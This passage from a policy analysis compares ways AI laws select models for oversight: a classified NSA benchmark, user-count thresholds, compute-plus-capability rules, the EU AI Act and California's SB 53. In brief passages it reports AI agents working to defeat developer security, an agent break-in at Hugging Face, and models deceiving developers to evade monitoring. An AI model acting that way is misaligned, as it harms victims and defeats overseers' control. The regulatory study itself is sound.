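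The agencies finished the detailed rules by the beginning of August, but the White House has not published them. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), based on people briefed at the White House, describes a covered model as one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. A closed model is one whose developer keeps its parameters private. The same people said that "state of the art" has no clear definition.

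The order itself doesn't mention excluding open models, and the exclusion has nothing to do with capability. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that the exclusion seems to cover the models that worry Washington most, the downloadable ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. One practical explanation comes from the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a scheme built on cooperation was never the right tool for Chinese models. But the exclusion also leaves American companies that publish their parameters unsure whether they can submit a model.

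"State of the art" is also a poor criterion because, if it means close to the best, a model could stop qualifying when a competitor released a better one, even if the older model could still break into the same networks. A fixed score on the NSA's benchmark would avoid this problem. The agencies may well use one, but outsiders can't tell.

One advantage of the secrecy is that developers can't train their models on the questions, so a classified benchmark should avoid one of the problems that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI found the other problem, tests that rejected correct answers, because it could examine the tests. If the NSA's benchmark contains similar mistakes, only people with a security clearance can discover them.

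The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. This would take more time and money, but it is a sensible way to check a secret test without publishing the questions.

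Developers have trouble planning around the rules too. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that officials showed companies the final version at a meeting but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies are largely relying on memory. A company can work out before training whether the EU's rule will require it to notify anyone, whereas under the American rule it has to build at least part of a model and then ask.

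It's difficult to judge how well the selection has worked. CBS News reported that nobody has to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place, and *Five questions the US government should answer* (De Mooy, 2026) pointed out that the agencies don't have to disclose how they assess models either. The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued for the records in September. Its account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), claims that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. That claim goes further than the order's text, which rules out compulsory approval, although companies that want the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse.

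The government declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did provide an index of what it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a report by a small news site, the index lists 28 messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September about partners cleared for early access to a covered model, and a seven-page framework dated 31 July.

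If that description is accurate, officials have treated at least one model as covered, and they were clearing partners for one about five weeks before the date on the framework. Perhaps the benchmark was ready early, or officials already knew which models worried them and didn't need a benchmark. The government has also acted on a model's abilities without relying on voluntary review. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

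The benchmark also covers a narrow subject, so a model that was excellent at biology and poor at hacking could score too low for designation. The same CBS News article reports that Anthropic had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, so the omission matters. A regulator could add benchmarks for biology, chemistry and other subjects, but each would need its own experts, threshold and checks for faulty questions.

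The framework also has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios. When a filter misses a dangerous model, an incident may be the first sign of the mistake. The government could at least publish how many models it has tested, how many it has designated and how many later caused harm, without revealing the benchmark questions.

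## The number of users as a filter

A user count measures how widely people use a model, which training compute and capability tests do not. It costs a regulator very little to obtain, because companies already count their users for investors and advertisers.

### What counts as a user

A registered user has opened an account, perhaps years ago, and may never have come back. A monthly active user has used the service at least once in the month, with or without an account. A business customer is a company that pays for access, whether for five employees or for an app with millions of users, and a count of business customers leaves out those users.

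Whether a rule applies can depend on which of these counts it uses. In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, 50 million paying subscribers and over 9 million paid business accounts, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*, a Russian news report that relays Bloomberg. A threshold of 100 million would have covered ChatGPT if it applied to weekly users, but not if it applied to paying subscribers or paid business accounts.

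Business accounts are the hardest to interpret. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on the market power of large platforms, counts each business account as one business user, according to the compliance firm Prighter's copy of the text. A hospital with 8,000 staff on one account would therefore count the same as a one-person consultancy.

None of these counts shows how much people use a service. Someone who asks one question a month and someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day each count as one monthly active user. The number of questions would be a better guide to accidents, since any answer could be wrong, but companies have no agreed way to count questions. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that the company has not explained how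 it made the comparison.

### From a service to the models behind it

A developer can count the users of its own chatbot because they come to its website or app. If a bank builds the same model into a banking app, the developer sees only requests from the bank's servers.

Here is an invented model that runs four services:

| Service | Monthly users |
|---|---|
| A phone maker's assistant | 30 million |
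| The developer's own chatbot | 20 million |
| A banking app | 8 million |
| A homework helper | 5 million |

The user counts of the four services add up to 63 million, but many people use more than one. If everyone who uses the three smaller services also uses the phone assistant, the model has only 30 million users. No single service would cross a threshold of 45 million, but the model might, and the regulator could not tell from these figures. To measure the overlap, the four companies would have to compare customer lists, which few customers would want.

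One service may also use several models. A chatbot can send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large one, and a company can quickly switch to another supplier's model. The regulator would need the company's logs to work out how many of the chatbot's users were using each model.

The developer of a model that anyone can download cannot count its users. A company that downloads the file once can serve ten million customers from its own copy. Another company might start 500 new servers a day, each of which downloads the file again, producing 15,000 downloads a month for a product with few users. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments may need other ways to monitor the market, especially for open models. Governments could start by surveying large companies and the firms that host models, though these surveys would miss copies on private computers.

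### Which risks grow with use

Accidents depend on use in a simple way:

accidents a month = users × conversations per user × accidents per conversation

If a chatbot gives a dangerously wrong answer about medicines once in 10 million conversations, and 50 million people each have 20 conversations a month, it will give about 100 such answers a month. With 5,000 testers who use it equally often, it would give one about every eight years.

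Wider use of a model also produces more biased outputs, but the people they harm are often not users. If 200 employers used a hiring tool to screen 10 million applicants, the user count would be 200. This is why Bommasani and colleagues want measures of impact to consider the type of use as well as the amount, with employment, housing and health among the areas that matter most. Business use in particular increases dependence on a model. If most hospitals in a country rely on one model to summarise case notes, a faulty update affects them all at once.

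Heim and Koessler think user numbers track misuse only to some extent. To see why, suppose one user in a million is willing and able to use a model for a serious attack. The chance that at least one such person has access is about 0.5 percent with 5,000 users, 63 percent with a million, and over 99.9 percent with 10 million. For an attack that needs only one capable person, going from 10 million users to a billion therefore hardly changes the chance that such a person has access. User numbers above that level still matter for fraud and harassment, where each additional offender adds harm.

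That calculation also assumes that attackers choose models at random. A competent attacker will look for the most helpful model, and might be among its first 300 customers.

Theft and accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in, have little to do with how many users a model has. Heim and Koessler add that user numbers may not track the risk that a model pursues aims its developer never intended. Such a model may cause harm even if only one company gives it control of a computer network.

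### A companion and a closed test

Companion chatbots act as a friend or partner. One with 8 million monthly users might run on a small model that can't write malware or solve a hard mathematics problem. The model would fall far below a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and no test for dangerous capabilities would flag it. But if one user in 1,000 became seriously dependent on the chatbot, that would be 8,000 people, some of them children. A threshold of 1 million users would catch this chatbot without any testing, while a threshold of 45 million would miss it.

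A filter based on the number of users would miss a model that is better at hacking than any other if its developer had given it only to 40 outside testers. Lowering the threshold to 40 wouldn't help, because it would then include almost every model ever released. The count would rise only once the developer released the model widely, which would be too late for precautions against theft or misuse by the testers.

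### The 45 million threshold

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online services deal with illegal and harmful content, is the best-developed example of a law that selects services by their number of users. Its strictest duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the EU's population. The Commission must adjust this threshold if the population changes by 5 percent or more, according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

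Every six months, platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly users over the previous six months. The European Commission's non-binding *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains whom to include. Users count even if they have no account and buy nothing. For a search engine, only people who enter a query and see results count. Companies should avoid counting the same person twice where possible, but the law does not authorise them to track people for this purpose. Someone who uses a service on both a phone and a laptop without logging in may therefore be counted twice. Companies may leave out bots if they can identify them.

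A service that crosses the threshold takes on the extra duties only after the Commission designates it. The Commission can ask the company for its latest user figure or use other data, but it must let the company respond. The service then has four months from notification to comply with the duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks it creates for society, paying for a yearly outside audit and giving approved researchers access to data. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 6 percent of worldwide revenue, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The Commission can withdraw the designation if the service stays below 45 million users for a year.

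Even a simple user count can be disputed in court. *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, mentions earlier challenges by Amazon and Zalando. Zalando, a fashion retailer that also hosts other sellers, argued that only visitors who had seen those sellers' goods should count, but it lost in the EU's General Court in 2025.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

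OpenAI publishes a figure for ChatGPT's search feature, which looks things up on the web:

| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third from Travel Tomorrow, the fourth from Search Engine Journal, and the last from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

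In March 2025 the service was 8 percent below the threshold. Its six-month average had probably passed 45 million by late spring, but the public learned of it only in October, when the next published figure was 2.7 times the threshold. The Commission designated ChatGPT some ten months later, on 31 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the company has until January 2027 to comply, about 20 months after the service probably crossed the threshold.

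Most of this delay arose because the Commission had to decide what ChatGPT was, since the count of 120 million users was clearly above the threshold of 45 million. In 2025 the Commission's spokesman said that language models might fall under the Act "on a 'case-by-case basis'", as GDN Online reported. The Commission was still assessing the question the following April, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026). It eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. A rule written for AI services could avoid this argument by defining them directly.

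The published figure also leaves out much of what people do with ChatGPT. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that search users are only part of its EU audience. Someone who confides in the chatbot every night but never triggers a web search isn't counted. The designation doesn't seem to separate the search feature from the rest, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. It is still unclear whether the Commission will insist on that.

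Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* says that what a service does matters more than what its owner calls it, and predicts that providers of other assistants with web search will study the decision closely. If the companion chatbot doesn't search the web and keeps conversations private, however, it is probably neither a search engine nor a platform, so the Act's strictest duties would not apply to it even with 60 million users.

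The designation also applies to the service, not the model. Replacing the model inside ChatGPT doesn't change OpenAI's duties. If OpenAI sells the same model to another company, that company's product needs its own designation.

### Why an average is late

Some of the delay comes from the arithmetic of a six-month average. These are invented figures for a fast-growing service, in millions:

| Month | Users that month | Average of the last six months |
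|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | – |
| 2 | 10 | – |
| 3 | 20 | – |
| 4 | 30 | – |
| 5 | 40 | – |
| 6 | 50 | 25.8 |
| 7 | 60 | 35.0 |
| 8 | 60 | 43.3 |
| 9 | 60 | 50.0 |

The monthly number of users passes 45 million in month 6, but the average passes 45 million only in month 9, when it no longer includes the low early months. At the accident rate used earlier, with 20 conversations per user, the service would give about 340 dangerous answers in months 6 to 8.

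The publication schedule can add more time. If the company's reporting periods end in months 6 and 12, its first report will show 25.8 million, and the public won't see a figure above the threshold until after month 12. If designation then takes two months and compliance four, the duties would start in month 18, a year after the monthly figure crossed the threshold. The Commission could shorten this delay by asking the company for its latest average in month 9.

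The average does, however, help prevent a brief surge in users from triggering a yearly audit, which would make little sense for a passing fashion. A service that attracts 60 million visitors in one month and 10 million in each of the other five averages about 18 million. A regulator could use the latest month's count to trigger a less burdensome duty, such as notification, and keep the average for the more burdensome ones.

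### User thresholds in AI laws

China, South Korea and California all use much lower numbers, in laws written for AI.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, cover chatbots that imitate a person and form an emotional relationship with the user. A December 2025 draft from the country's internet regulator required a security assessment once a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The final rules may set different numbers. The draft's two thresholds would cover both a service with fewer accounts that people use regularly and one with a million accounts that people rarely open. The draft also required an assessment at launch, so a company could not wait until it had users to look for problems.

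Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, a foreign company with no office in the country must appoint a local representative if its AI services average at least 1 million daily users there over three months. Its revenue may also trigger this requirement. Daily counts are much lower than monthly ones. If each monthly user uses the services on six days out of 30, 1 million daily users correspond to 5 million monthly users.

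California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies that make a publicly accessible generative AI system with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. They must offer a free tool that detects images, video and audio made by their system, and put a hidden mark in that content. They must also require companies that license the system to apply the same marking, so the Act extends to some products whose users the developer never sees.

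The threshold in the Chinese draft is about 0.007 percent of the country's population, whereas the DSA's is about 10 percent of the EU's. A low threshold suits companion services because the harm falls on individual users and doesn't depend on how many other people use the service. It is also affordable when it requires only a single assessment or a local representative, which costs far less than yearly audits.

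These three laws and the DSA apply their user thresholds to services or the companies behind them. The EU's AI Act is unusual in letting the Commission consider the reach of a model itself, as one criterion among several.

### Figures available before release

A regulator can best count a model's users before release when the company plans to put the model into a service that people already use. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to Sostav, so OpenAI can expect any new default model there to have an enormous audience within days. The regulator can ask where the company plans to use the model and look up that service's latest user count, without needing a forecast.

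The existing audience also limits how many people a new feature can reach at first. If a company's office software has 30 million monthly users in the EU, and between a tenth and all of them try its new assistant, the assistant will have 3 to 30 million users, which is below the DSA's threshold. For an email service with 100 million users, the range would be 10 to 100 million, which crosses the threshold, so the regulator would have to decide whether to act on the highest figure. Acting on it would be cautious, but it would also cover a harmless spelling checker that the company installs for everyone.

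A company could supply its own forecast instead. It would have a reason to choose a low one, though it would have to explain why it told the regulator to expect 20 million users after promising its investors 60 million. The forecast would also cover only the products the company had planned, and a contract with a phone maker six months later could multiply the number of users.

Newcomers' user counts are harder to predict, even for the newcomers themselves. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no large consumer service to add it to. Within a few months, ChatGPT had more than 100 million users worldwide.

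## Pairing compute with capability tests

Heim and Koessler suggest pairing training compute, which is available early, with capability tests to catch the most capable models. They expect this pairing to matter more if compute becomes a worse proxy for risk. How a legislator pairs the two affects how many models need testing and who is disadvantaged when the evidence is unclear.

### Four ways to join two metrics

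A law can cover a model only if its compute and its test score each exceed a threshold. The regulator then has to prove both, so a developer can avoid the rules by successfully contesting either. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, takes roughly this approach to companies. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026), it would create a state commission to regulate "frontier AI companies". The definition of such a company includes six measures of scale, one of which is training a system with more than 10^26 operations, and a separate requirement for the capability of the systems the company controls.

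A law can instead treat either measure as sufficient. The regulator then has to prove only one, and low compute doesn't exempt a model that does well on the test. But a low-compute model has no score until somebody tests it, so either the state or the developers must pay to test many ordinary models.

The regulator can also use the measures one after the other. Every model above a compute floor is tested, and the heavier duties apply only to those with high scores. This is logically the same as requiring both thresholds at once, but in practice the compute floor can be much lower, since crossing it leads only to a test. The developer has to report its compute and submit the model, and the regulator has to show that the score is high enough.

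A rebuttable presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the test result is unclear, or nobody runs a test, the model stays under the rules. With a compute floor followed by a test, an unclear result would instead free the model from the heavier duties.

### Six invented models

Suppose a capability score of 150 marks the models that deserve close scrutiny, and that the scores are accurate, which real ones often aren't.

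| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26 | 160 |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | 120 |
| C | 6 × 10^25 | 158 |
| D | 2 × 10^25 | 130 |
| E | 8 × 10^24 | 152 |
| F | 5 × 10^23 | 90 |

The regulator should find A, C and E. A compute threshold of 10^26 alone would select A and B, which is one correct choice and one needless inclusion. These are the results of combining compute with the test:

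| Rule | Models to test | Models selected | Missed | Needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required (10^26 and 150) | A, B | A | C, E | None |
| Either sufficient (10^26 or 150) | C, D, E, F | A, B, C, E | None | B |
| Compute floor of 10^25, then the test | A, B, C, D | A, C | E | None |
| Presumption above 10^25 | Those whose developers object | A, B, C, D at first, then A and C | E | B and D, until their developers rebut the presumption |

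Requiring models to meet both a compute threshold of 10^26 and a capability test is a poor choice here. It removes B, a harmless model, but still misses C and E, as compute alone does, because adding a second requirement can only shorten the list.

Treating either measure as sufficient finds every model of concern and needs four tests. The compute floor also needs four, but that is a coincidence in a set of only six models. In the earlier example of 2,000 models a year, 40 exceeded the regulator's first compute threshold and 200 exceeded a lower one. If those thresholds were 10^26 and 10^25, the either-sufficient rule would require testing the 1,960 models below 10^26, while the compute floor would require testing the 200 above 10^25. At €20,000 per model, benchmarks would cost €39.2 million under the either-sufficient rule and €4 million under the compute floor. At €500,000 per model, full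 evaluations would cost €980 million and €100 million, respectively.

Lowering the compute floor to 5 × 10^24 would add E, which the current floor misses, to the models tested and still leave out F. Suppose that in the larger market the lower floor brought in 300 more models, and that testing them had a 5 percent chance of preventing €1 billion of harm. The expected saving would be €50 million, which is more than the €6 million cost of running benchmarks on them but less than the €150 million cost of fully evaluating them all. A regulator can therefore afford a much lower floor if it uses cheap benchmarks to decide which models above the floor get the expensive evaluation.

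Real tests make mistakes, and each rule combines them differently. Suppose a compute threshold catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly selects 2 percent of harmless ones, while a test catches 90 percent and wrongly selects 5 percent. If the errors are independent, the shares of dangerous models that the two simplest rules catch are:

both required: 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent

either sufficient: 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 98 percent

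Requiring models to meet both the compute and capability criteria would wrongly select about 2 of 1,990 harmless models, while accepting either would wrongly select about 137. Legislators should therefore require both for duties that are very expensive, and accept either where missing a dangerous model would be far worse than inspecting a harmless one.

The 98 percent figure is probably too optimistic, because the two errors are likely to occur together. A specialised biology model, for example, may use little compute and also do badly on a general test. A separate, lower compute threshold for models in that subject could catch it. The 2023 US order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. ESM3, the protein model that falls below the EU's threshold, used ten times as much compute as the order's biology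 threshold.

### The EU's presumption, step by step

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The article lists benchmarks among the ways to establish this, but the Act as adopted doesn't name a benchmark or set a passing score. The only numerical threshold in Article 51 is for training compute. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

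Under Article 52, providers have two weeks to notify the European Commission, and that period can start as soon as a provider learns that its model will cross the threshold. The provider of C would therefore have to notify the Commission before training. According to the Act's recitals, early notice is especially important for models that a company plans to release for download, because precautions are harder to take after release.

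The provider can send its arguments for an exemption with the notification. If the Commission finds them insufficient, it rejects them and the classification stands.

The provider of B could make a good case after training, since its model scored 40 points below A despite using almost as much compute. It would struggle to make that case at the time of notification, because it would have to argue that a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would produce a mediocre model, and few companies would pay for a run they expected to fail. A compute presumption therefore clears disappointing models only after their developers have taken on the early duties.

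Since added safeguards don't count in the provider's favour, its most promising rebuttal is that the model has low capability. This gives the provider a reason to test its own model badly, by using a weak harness or giving up after a few attempts. Even without that incentive, a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. The Commission should therefore be reluctant to accept a rebuttal that rests only on the provider's own tests. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

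E, with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the threshold, so there is no presumption for its provider to rebut. The Commission can still designate it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
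- benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomously the model can work and which tools it can use
- the model's reach among businesses and other users

Here the Commission has to justify designating a model. The provider must then wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons. A mistaken designation is therefore slow to correct, although the provider can also challenge it in court.

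In principle, E might not need a designation, because Article 51, read literally, covers any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. A provider whose tests showed that E matched the best models would therefore have to notify the Commission. But the Act requires thorough evaluation only of models already classified as posing systemic risk, so a provider that never tested E could honestly say it didn't know whether E matched the best models.

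The EU's approach would thus cover A, B, C and D from the start, allow B and D to be removed later, and cover E if somebody noticed it. For these six models, this is better than a compute threshold of 10^26. It also gives the Commission information it can use before training, which a rule based only on tests can't do. Its weakness is in finding models like E, because the Commission's power to designate them depends on what it knows about models that nobody has to report.

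The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that avoids reopening the whole law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block such an act within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has worked on how to identify high-impact capabilities, which a benchmark threshold would require.

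### California's fixed threshold

California's SB 53 has no rebuttable presumption and does not let officials designate models below its compute threshold. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. In the six-model example, this definition covers A and B but misses C and E.

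California's legislature considered a broader bill but narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, according to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and replaced it with a yearly report to the legislature in which the Department of Technology recommends changes. Lowering California's threshold therefore takes a new law, whereas the European Commission can lower the EU's by itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

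SB 53 uses capability tests only after compute has selected the developer. In July 2025, a committee proposed amendments requiring developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols. Under the final law, large frontier developers set those thresholds themselves. If a company sets a high threshold, its models will seldom cross it, so the arrangement depends on outsiders reading the published protocol and objecting.

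The department's first report on the definitions is due by 1 January 2027. It has to recommend whether and how to update them so that "frontier model" covers models at the frontier of development. The law tells the department what to consider:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
- comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and public bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it
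- how simple that decision is
- whether outsiders can verify it

The last three considerations support using a compute threshold, but not 10^26 in particular. A threshold of 10^25 would be just as simple and verifiable, and would also cover C. If McCandlish is right that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, the present definition fails at its stated purpose.

The department must also align with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with the purposes of California's act, but so far there is little to align with. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) explains that the June 2026 presidential order starts from tested cyber capability. The order's benchmark is classified, however, so outsiders could not verify a Californian definition that relied on it.

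*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so other states could copy a poor threshold from California.

### The recommendations of November 2026

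California has also considered going well beyond SB 53. In September 2026, Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26*, which cites apparent attempts to use AI products to create bioweapons, as well as AI agents that worked to defeat their developers' security. The state's Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November, with advice from four outside experts.

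Accounts of the report differ on which companies its new standards would cover. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes baseline standards for "all AI companies", with independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Anadolu Agency, describes requirements for major developers of advanced models.

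The difference greatly affects cost. A rule that every developer must have an emergency contact needs no filter, but a requirement for independent testing at every stage does, because otherwise California would have to pay for tests of even spam detectors. Legislators would have to choose that filter when they wrote the bill.

The report also proposes requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The state could also limit the use of AI to design AI. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes this limit as a cap on the computing power a company can devote to having AI systems do AI research. This computing power is separate from training compute. A company could train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP,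 then run thousands of copies of it as researchers, using many times more compute than the training did. A threshold on research compute would cover this company even though its model falls below a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

None of this is binding without legislation. Wiblin reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in out of scope?

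McCandlish claims that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the regulations because they rely on a threshold of 10^26 operations. For SB 53, this can be true only if none of the OpenAI models involved exceeded that threshold. His disclosure about Anthropic's models is not evidence of this, because OpenAI trained the models that broke in.

Even a much lower threshold might not have made the break-in reportable. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and most categories of these involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether their test was designed to provoke such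 behaviour.

The compute threshold may have been one obstacle, and the definition of an incident was probably another. The November recommendations address the definition by calling for broader incident reporting. They also call for critical incidents to be reported within 48 hours instead of 15 days, as Jefferson Public Radio notes. Broader reporting would also help reveal missed models like E if it applied below the compute threshold.

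California's attorney general is suing OpenAI to hold it responsible for attacks by its agents, including the break-in. A lawsuit can compensate victims and deter other companies, but it comes after the damage.

### Defining the frontier by distance from the best

The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* covers models no more than a year behind the best. One way to apply it is to take the best test score from a year ago and include every model that scores at least that high today.

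Suppose A, with 160, is now the best model and the record a year ago was 145. Without using any compute figure, the definition would cover A, C and E, which is the right list. But someone would have to test all six models to find out which ones it covers. If the regulator tested only models above 10^25 FLOP, it would miss E again.

Companies can also largely predict whether this version will apply to them. A company that plans to release a model in a year already knows the threshold, because it is today's best score. If the company hopes to beat that score, it can assume that the rules will apply and secure its systems before training. The uncertainty is mostly a problem for companies that expect to score close to 160, since they can't know their exact score in advance.

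The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is also relative, but it leaves no margin for models slightly behind the best. Taken literally, "match or exceed" would cover A and exclude C because of a two-point difference that might disappear in a repeat test. Including models up to a year behind the best makes such small differences between the leaders irrelevant.

The bigger problem is that the threshold rises with the record. If the record reaches 175 next year, the threshold will be 175 a year later, and none of today's six models will meet it, although A, C and E will be as dangerous as before.

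A regulator could use either the fixed score of 150 or last year's record, whichever is lower. In the example, the threshold would be 145 now and 150 from next year. No dangerous model would drop off the list simply because a competitor had improved. However, the list would keep growing, which the relative definition was partly meant to avoid.

The growing list would be easier to manage if some models on it needed less scrutiny than others. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a basic level of audit, matching the peak of current practice, for frontier AI in general. For the companies closest to the state of the art, it sets a near-term goal of a deeper audit that uses more private information and relies less on the company's own statements. A regulator could likewise use the fixed threshold to assign basic duties and the relative threshold to decide where to send its best staff.

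### Using tests to move the compute threshold

Capability tests can also help regulators set a compute threshold without being used to decide any individual company's case. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose this as part of a plan to halt training runs above a worldwide compute limit. One of the paper's eight authors is affiliated with PauseAI, a group that campaigns for such a halt, but the method would also work for a much milder law.

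They reject capability evaluations as the main trigger because a test for known dangers can't reveal ways of failing that nobody has thought of. They would instead give models a broad set of tests of general ability. When a model reaches a given level with less compute than the previous best needed, regulators would lower the compute threshold. A simple version is:

new threshold = lowest compute that reaches the chosen score ÷ safety margin

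If the regulator has tested only A and B, the lowest compute among tested models that reach 150 is A's 3 × 10^26. Testing C lowers it to 6 × 10^25, and testing E lowers it to 8 × 10^24. Dividing that by a safety margin of three would give a new threshold of about 2.7 × 10^24, which covers the harmless B and D along with every other model in the example except F.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial margin because evaluations are imprecise. Another reason for a margin is that algorithms improve between updates. If the regulator revises the threshold once a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third over that year, a margin of three is just enough to keep the threshold valid until the next revision. If the compute needed falls to a sixth, the margin has to be six, and the threshold becomes 1.3 × 10^24. Updating every six months would allow margins of about 1.7 and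 2.4 respectively, so the threshold would include fewer models needlessly.

The method has advantages over filtering models by testing each one. Developers would still know before training whether the rules applied to them. One faulty benchmark question couldn't put a particular company on or off the list, and the regulator would need to test only a sample of models.

But the sample has to include models below the current threshold, or the regulator will never discover that the threshold is too high. Suppose 1,800 models a year fall below 10^25 FLOP. Benchmarking a random 5 percent of them would cost €1.8 million and have only a one in 20 chance of including E. The regulator should instead choose models with unusually good public results and those trained on a stronger model's answers.

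E might also be a misleading guide. If its developer trained it on answers from A, then 8 × 10^24 FLOP was enough only because someone else had already used 3 × 10^26 to train A. Lowering the threshold for everyone would bring in many developers that didn't use this method and whose models are much weaker. But ignoring E would also be a mistake if A is on sale and anyone can copy the method. The regulator has to judge how many other developers are likely to do the same, which can't be determined from the formula.

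Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out which evaluations to use. They suggest that the Commission could revise thresholds quickly through delegated acts. Their method suits California less well because its legislature would have to vote on every change, although the department's yearly report would be a good place to publish the test results.

### When a modified model needs another test

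A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and developers keep changing their models after release. Testing every version thoroughly would be too expensive, so regulators need some way to tell when a change is large enough to justify new tests.

Existing rules and proposals mostly use inputs to decide which modified models to cover. The Commission's guideline threshold for companies that modify somebody else's model is a third of the original training compute. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered some fine-tuned versions of large models. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the fine-tuning had to exceed an amount of compute set by a state agency and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 is broader in one respect. According to a summary in the National Law Review, it requires a transparency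 report for each new or substantially modified frontier model.

Suppose the company behind D licenses it to another firm, which spends 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning and raises its score from 130 to 152. This 22-point gain equals the difference between GPT-4o and o3 on Anthropic's index. The modified D is now a model of concern, but the Commission would normally not treat the firm as the provider of a new model, because the extra training used only 5 percent of D's original compute, far below the one-third threshold.

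The change in the test score is a better sign. The developer could run the €20,000 set of benchmarks on each significant version and repeat the full evaluation if the score rose by more than, say, five points. It should compare the new score with the last fully evaluated version's, not the previous version's. Otherwise six updates of four points each would raise the score by 24 points without triggering another evaluation.

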